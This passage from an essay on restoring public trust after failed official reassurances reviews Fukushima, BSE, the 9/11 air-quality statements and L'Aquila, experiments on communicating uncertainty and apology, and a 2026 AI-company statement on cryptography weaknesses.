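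In 2008, staff at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami at its Fukushima Daiichi plant could reach nearly 16 metres, more than twice the height the plant could withstand. The company commissioned further study but built no new defences. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people left their homes. TEPCO later admitted it had feared that new safety measures would make the public think the existing plant was unsafe. British officials had the same problem with BSE, where contingency plans risked alarming the public.

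Japan then tried almost every recommended remedy. TEPCO's president knelt before evacuees to apologise, and the company has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation. A parliamentary commission called the accident man-made. The old regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so in 2012 the government replaced it with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, which holds its meetings in public. The new body set stricter requirements in 2013. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* reports that only 15 reactors have since met them and restarted. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, according to American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026).

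Since 2013, the Asahi Shimbun, a national newspaper, has polled the public on restarting reactors. The table combines its results with others from the same series, reported in World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* and NAMPA's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026).

| Asahi poll | For restarting | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2021 | About 30% | 50–60% |
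| 2022 | 38% | 47% |
| 2023 | 51% | 42% |
| 2024 | 50% | 35% |
| 2026 | 51% | 35% |

Support hardly changed in the new regulator's first nine years. It rose only when energy became expensive after Russia invaded Ukraine. In the 2023 poll, 81 percent of respondents said energy costs had become a greater burden. Free Malaysia Today's *Most Japanese back nuclear power for first time since Fukushima* (2022) reports a different newspaper's poll from March 2022, when power prices were surging, in which 53 percent supported restarts if safety could be ensured. Adnkronos' *2026 POLLS* (2026) adds that the government now expects artificial intelligence to increase demand for electricity.

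Another series shows no further rise in support for restarting nuclear plants. Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) found 44.7 percent in favour and 26.1 percent against, compared with 48.4 and 27.9 percent in July 2022. The rest had no opinion or did not know.

None of these polls measures trust. A family with a high electricity bill may want the reactors back but doubt the people who run them, and local opinion about TEPCO suggests that many people feel this way. In January 2026 the company restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Niigata prefecture, its first restart since the accident. According to WNYC's *Japan reactor restart sparks fresh fears over nuclear waste storage*, it had fitted filtered vents and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions. A prefectural survey published a few months before the restart found that nearly 70 percent of residents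 were worried about TEPCO running the plant. Security failures there had given them a new reason to worry, and had led the regulator to bar TEPCO from operating the plant from 2021 until the end of 2023.

### Forgetting and growing up

Public trust can recover after a scandal even if nobody changes their mind, because people who remember the scandal die and others reach adulthood with no memory of it. Suppose that 60 percent of adults distrust a ministry after a scandal, compared with 30 percent of people too young to remember it. If the older group's views stay the same, national distrust will fall to 52.5 percent once the younger group makes up a quarter of all adults, and a pollster would report a recovery of 7.5 points.

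Surveys in Japan and Britain suggest that wariness after a failed reassurance is weaker among young people. National Herald's *Japan slowly returns to nuclear power 15 years after Fukushima disaster* reports that 66 percent of Japanese aged 18 to 29 supported restarts in the 2026 Asahi poll, 15 points above the national figure. The youngest of them were three years old when the reactors melted down. In Atkinson's 2010 survey, 5 percent of Britons aged 16 to 25 were concerned about BSE, compared with 16 percent of all adults.

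Forgetting is only part of the explanation, at least in Britain. The same young people were also less worried than their elders about salt, pesticides and food prices, and those worries had nothing to do with remembering 1996. To separate the effects of ageing from real changes of mind, researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly, which was not done in any of these series.

### The air in Lower Manhattan

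The collapse of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 covered Lower Manhattan in dust that contained asbestos, glass fibres and pulverised concrete. A week later Christine Todd Whitman, who led the US Environmental Protection Agency, said she was glad to reassure New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe.

The agency's own inspector general reported in August 2003 that the agency had not had enough data to make this statement. Results for several pollutants, including fine particles, were not yet available, and more than a quarter of the dust samples the agency had analysed by then contained asbestos above its 1 percent benchmark. The report also found that White House officials had persuaded the agency to add reassuring language to its press releases and remove cautions. The agency replied that it had been speaking about long-term risks to the general public from outdoor air,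 and had always told workers at the site to wear respirators. But "safe to breathe" left out those conditions, just as "beef is safe" had left out the slaughterhouse precautions.

Given the evidence available that week, this was a clearer case of playing down a risk than the early statements on BSE, because the inspector general could compare the press releases with their drafts and with the laboratory results.

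Redress came slowly. In 2002 the agency offered to clean or test homes in Lower Manhattan, and did so for about 4,000. Residents sued Whitman. A judge called her conduct "conscience-shocking" in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the claim against her in 2008. In January 2011 President Obama signed a law that set up a long-term health programme and reopened a compensation fund. Whitman apologised in a 2016 interview with the *Guardian*, but said she had done her best with what she knew. No one seems to have tracked New Yorkers' trust in the agency through these years, so it is unknown how the cleaning, the money and the apology affected it.

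### L'Aquila

In early 2009, small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. A local technician alarmed residents by predicting a large one, and on 31 March the national Civil Protection Department convened its expert commission there. A wiretap later showed that the department's head had described the meeting as a media operation to calm people.

The department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a television interview just before the meeting that scientists considered the situation favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists do not accept that small tremors make a large earthquake less likely by releasing energy. Osman and Jenkins, in *Making sense of risk communications*, treat the case as a failure to pass on good scientific evidence, since the scientists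 knew that they could neither predict an earthquake nor rule one out.

Six days later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Many families in L'Aquila traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor. Relatives testified that some victims had felt tremors that evening but stayed inside because of what the authorities had said.

In October 2012 a court found De Bernardinis and six scientists who had attended the meeting guilty of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later, so only De Bernardinis, who had reassured the public, remained convicted.

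The trial may have made officials more cautious but no more accurate. In January 2013, three months after the first verdict, authorities in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany responded to a tremor by urging people to leave their homes. Thousands spent the night outside, but no large earthquake followed. Officials who can go to prison for a false reassurance but not for a false alarm have good reason to warn people. Residents who sleep in their cars because of a false alarm may take the next warning less seriously.

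### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Inquiries and campaigners recommend much the same remedies after every failure. The evidence that they restore trust is thin.

| Remedy | Where authorities or companies tried it | What is known about its effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Fukushima, New York | No survey isolates it |
| Public inquiry | BSE, Fukushima | Trust in British ministers did not rise after the BSE Inquiry reported |
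| New independent body | BSE, Fukushima | High early trust in the British agency, with no earlier baseline; support for Japanese restarts flat for nine years |
| Open meetings and published advice | BSE, Fukushima | No test separate from the new bodies |
| Compensation | BSE, Fukushima, New York | No survey isolates it |
| Criminal trial | L'Aquila, Fukushima | No survey isolates it |

A new independent body has the best record, but only in Britain. Unlike the Agriculture Ministry, the Food Standards Agency was new, had no duty to help farmers, and met in public. It also took over when the epidemic in cattle was already fading. Its surveys cannot show which of these differences people were responding to. Few shoppers are likely to have watched a board meeting, so if openness helped, it was probably because journalists and campaigners found less to expose.

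Even the government's own account of its reforms showed how fragile they were. In February 2001 the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, told MPs that he would publish the scientific advice behind his decisions (Hansard, 2001). The MP Robert Maclennan replied that only a legal duty would bind Brown's successors. Brown was also unusually comfortable because he was describing the other party's mistakes. Being open about one's own failures is harder, and the British record has little evidence of ministers attempting it.

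The same debate showed that a remedy can matter to victims regardless of its effect on polls. A national survey of 1,000 people would probably include none of the families affected by vCJD. Brown told MPs that, the day before, the health secretary had announced interim payments of £25,000 to each of these families. Another MP, Paul Tyler, said that farmers and families felt "bitterly betrayed" because no one in office at the time had apologised or explained. One couple whose daughter had died wanted to know why nobody was standing trial.

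It was easier to win back beef customers than public trust. Sales recovered after the government removed older cattle from the food supply, shops labelled mince and prices fell. Shoppers could see or taste the benefits of these changes without trusting the government. Better evidence on trust would require an agency to ask the public the same question in the same words every year, starting before anything goes wrong. The Agriculture Ministry spent a decade reassuring the public about beef but, as far as Parliament could learn in 2002, never surveyed people to find out whether they believed it.

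## Experiments on admitting uncertainty and error

Trust changed after BSE and Fukushima for so many reasons that nobody can tell how much openness contributed. Researchers can isolate its effect by giving people different versions of the same announcement and asking how much they trust the speaker. In most of these experiments, speakers who admitted uncertainty lost little or no trust at the time, and some evidence suggests they kept more of it when later news contradicted them. But people who hear about a product's drawbacks may refuse it, and an agency that expresses more doubt than the evidence supports can lose trust.

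### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Slovic based his claim that trust is easier to destroy than to create partly on a small study, described in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993). He asked 103 students to imagine 45 news events about the management of a nuclear power plant in their community, and to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly each would affect their trust. Bad news, such as a cover-up of safety problems, had far more effect than good news, such as the careful selection and training of staff. The only good news with a substantial effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

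The comparison was uneven. A cover-up is extraordinary, while most people expect a nuclear plant to train its staff carefully, so hearing that it does tells them little. The students were also predicting their reactions, which may differ from how they would actually react.

Existing attitudes could produce the same pattern. People who already dislike a technology tend to believe bad news about it and doubt good news, so a survey of mostly hostile people will make trust look fragile. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) tested this in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* by asking 396 people in Britain about events involving GM food. Bad news again had more effect on average, but people with clear views for or against GM food mostly interpreted the events to fit those views. Bad news still outweighed good news among people in the middle, so Slovic's asymmetry seems to describe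 the undecided better than it describes committed supporters.

### Giving a range

Officials often worry that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also read either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

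*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17 percent of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. The range was 10 to 34 percent.

The table shows how each kind of uncertainty changed trust compared with giving a single figure. Changes are in standard deviations, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

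| | Trust in the number: range | Trust in the number: words only | Trust in the source: range | Trust in the source: words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments combined | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.03 (n.s.) | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.04 (n.s.) | −0.09 |

People who saw a range trusted the number slightly less, which is reasonable because the range showed that it was imprecise. They trusted the people who produced it about as much as before. The vague sentence reduced trust more, perhaps because a range suggests that the experts know how wrong they could be.

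The result also held outside the laboratory. Van der Bles and colleagues showed readers of a BBC News article different versions of the unemployment rate, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Readers who saw 3.9 percent with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 thought the figure less certain, but their trust in it, in the statisticians and in the journalist did not change significantly.

Admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in either set of experiments. Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less. They did not find this effect in their own second study of 2,309 Britons, who read estimates of current or future deaths. Ihlen, Fladmoe and Steen-Johnsen (2024) list other research in which uncertainty caused confusion and made people doubt the competence of health authorities.

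These results are hard to apply to a new danger, because a numerical range usually comes from data. The Southwood group could not have calculated one for the chance that BSE infects people, and nobody can calculate one for the chance of losing control of AI. Officials in that position can often express uncertainty only in words, which lowered trust more than numerical ranges did in these experiments.

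### When the announcement proves wrong

Most experiments don't capture the risk an official takes by sounding confident, because they end before anyone learns whether the official was right. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) added a second stage. In November 2020, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read a confident announcement that the vaccine was 60 percent effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other half read that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that restrictions might end.

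The researchers expected the cautious announcement to do worse at first, but the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. Both groups then read that the best new research estimated the vaccine's effectiveness at nearer to 40 percent. Trust fell in both groups, but further in the one that had heard the confident version. This left a gap of 0.34 standard deviations, so roughly 63 percent of the cautious group trusted the representative more than the average member of the confident group did. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further in the confident group, but that gap was smaller and not quite statistically significant.

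The new figure of 40 percent was also outside the range given in the cautious announcement, so both announcements were wrong. Admitting that the data were limited seems to have softened the reaction, even though the range was too narrow. The experiment cannot show which words helped, because the confident speaker also made firmer promises about restrictions.

Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, isolated the effect of the range more carefully. In December 2020 they gave 2,165 people in Britain the same estimate of a hypothetical vaccine's safety or effectiveness, with or without a range around it. Later in the survey, participants read an update that matched the worst end of that range. In the safety version, the rate of serious side effects rose from 2 to 6 in 10,000.

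Giving a range at the start did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. After the bad news about effectiveness, those who had seen a range were more willing to have it than those who had not. The result for safety was in the same direction but just missed statistical significance. People who had seen a range were also more likely to say the update was what they had expected, which may explain why the range helped. Stedtnitz and colleagues did not measure trust in the speaker, so the evidence that candour protects an official's reputation comes mainly from the smaller study of 328 people.

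They also discuss a contrary result from Kelp and colleagues (2022), who found that uncertainty made people less willing to accept a vaccine. The more certain message in that study included a figure of 100 percent effectiveness against severe cases, while the uncertain one gave no figures, so readers may have been responding to the better news or the greater detail.

### Acceptance now, trust later

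A health agency will find it harder to tell people that its vaccine has worse side effects than another one than to give a range around an estimate. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, studied such admissions in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Participants read about a hypothetical vaccine and were given either specific information, good or bad, or vague reassurance, such as that its side effects were "acceptable".

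Specific bad news made people less willing to have the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. According to Stedtnitz and colleagues, open bad news was barely more damaging to acceptance than vague reassurance.

An invented example shows why the size of that difference matters. Suppose that glossing over a vaccine's side effects, rather than listing them, raises take-up by 4 percentage points. If the side effects later make the news, distrust lowers take-up of the next vaccine by 10 points. Reassurance then raises take-up overall only if the chance of such news is below 40 percent. If reassurance raises take-up of the first vaccine by just 1 point, which seems closer to what Petersen and colleagues found, the chance has to be below 10 percent.

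The sum counts people vaccinated now and people vaccinated later equally, though the two may not be equivalent. At the height of a pandemic, someone who hesitates for a month can die before the agency's reputation for honesty helps. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen acknowledges that politicians face a dilemma. He argues that officials can discuss a specific side effect with people who hesitate because of it, but have a harder time answering people who suspect a cover-up.

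Balanced information may be most useful with sceptics. The Harvard School of Public Health describes a trial in April 2021 that compared a message written to persuade Britons to have a COVID-19 vaccine with one that set out the evidence for and against it. Participants overall found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and those who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found it slightly more so.

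### When doubt or caution backfires

An agency can also mislead people by admitting too much doubt. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website from saying that vaccines do not cause autism to saying that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause it. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), by the social psychologist Robert Böhm and colleagues, tested the two versions on 2,989 American adults, some of whom read neither. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, people who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get them and trusted the CDC less. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

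The new text also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link, and that accusation alone could lower trust in the CDC. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage the uncertainty caused. One of the researchers, Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, explains in University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) that highlighting uncertainty where scientists broadly agree can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence". Like the British statements on beef, such wording leaves people with a false idea of what the evidence shows.

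Telling people about precautions can also alarm them. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz (2005) gave volunteers texts about the radio waves from mobile phones and their masts. Some texts also described precautions. Volunteers who read these thought the risk was greater and had less trust in the protection of public health.

Their reaction makes sense if people treat a precaution as a clue to what officials privately believe. A parent who reads that the council is moving phone masts away from schools may reasonably wonder what the council knows. But playing a precaution down can also do harm, as it did with the offal ban in British slaughterhouses. Explaining why a precaution is worthwhile may still cause some worry, but the people who have to carry it out will know what it is for.

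### Apology and denial

Once trust is lost, the best response seems to depend on whether people think the speaker was incompetent or dishonest. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, ran two experiments in which participants watched a recorded job interview with an accountant. A previous employer had accused the candidate of filing an incorrect tax return. In some versions the candidate had not known the tax rules well enough, and in others had broken them deliberately to please a client. The candidate either apologised or denied responsibility.

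An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was of incompetence, but a denial restored more when the accusation was of dishonesty. The usual explanation is that people accept that even a capable accountant can make a mistake, so they find an apology and a promise to learn believable. But they think an honest accountant would never cheat, so even one admission of cheating convinces them that the accountant is dishonest.

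Even so, denial is not a good policy for a guilty official. Kim and colleagues also found that apology worked better than denial when later evidence showed guilt, and worse when it showed innocence. A public inquiry with access to the files is likely to find out whether the official was guilty.

*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports similar experiments in two countries, in which refusing to comment worked badly against accusations of both dishonesty and incompetence. Asking people to withhold judgment helped someone accused of dishonesty no more than an apology did, and someone accused of incompetence no more than a denial did.

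After people lose someone's trust, their actions can matter more than their words. In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had volunteers play repeated rounds of a game in which they could entrust money to a partner. Partners who had behaved badly could win trust back by behaving well for several rounds, and a promise to change sped this up. But when the partner had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and a run of good behaviour. A short money game is a poor model of a government's reputation, but the effect of deception is relevant to failed reassurances.

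The public often can't tell whether an official who gave a false reassurance was mistaken or lying. Batteux and colleagues suggest that people may see unwarranted certainty as deliberately misleading. If so, a minister who left out all doubt may be accused of dishonesty, which is harder to recover from than an accusation of error. A minister who mentioned the doubt at the time has some evidence of good faith. Nobody has tested this whole sequence in one experiment, but it fits the sense of betrayal that the BSE Inquiry found after 1996.

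### The cryptography statement of December 2026

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to reassure the public about a danger they would not fully describe. While testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography, the mathematical methods for keeping data secret, that protects the internet. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. In a notice quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

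Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the NSA and two other government bodies announced the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged as investors tried to work out what the warnings meant. In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" (Anthropic, 2026).

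Outsiders can't check whether this is true, but they can check how precise it is, starting with whether it leaves out a condition, as "beef is safe" did. The companies list several measures they have taken that might keep the public safe: restricting access to the findings, tightening security around their most capable models, and adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop attacks. They also point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. But they leave readers to infer that the public is safe only as long as these measures hold and nobody else finds the same weaknesses.

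It is also unclear what period "immediate" covers, since it could mean this week or this year. The only future dates in the statement are for the companies' own systems, which they plan to move to the newer methods by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems moving earlier. This schedule suggests urgency, but it is not an estimate of when an attack might become possible. The NSA's notice also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A medical record sent today could therefore be exposed in a few years even if nobody can read it now, and the word "immediate" does not cover that danger.

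The companies do not say what would make them withdraw the reassurance. They could have named an event, such as another laboratory publishing the same weakness or someone demonstrating a working attack, or promised to review their position on a set date.

The statement is more specific in places. The companies write that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the papers Anthropic had recently published on another kind of cryptography. They also admit that they are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries, so readers at least know that the account is incomplete.

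CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government has said which standards are affected or whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. Without these details, people online made increasingly dire guesses, including that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The companies have a good reason for some of this secrecy, since details could help an attacker, and an estimate of how long the old methods will last might too. A review date, or a promise to announce any working attack, would reveal much less.

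If no bad news follows, the experiment by Batteux and colleagues suggests that the companies will have lost no trust by using the flat wording. If something contradicts their claims, they will probably lose more trust than if they had stated the limits of those claims. This prediction is tentative, because the participants were judging a government representative and an imaginary vaccine, and none of these experiments tested an AI company. More Americans already view AI negatively than positively, and Poortinga and Pidgeon's results suggest that people with negative views would readily believe news that the companies had been wrong.

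The early upgrade may worry people in the meantime, as the precautions against phone masts did. Readers who notice that both companies are rushing to replace their own cryptography may give that more weight than the assurance that there is no immediate threat.
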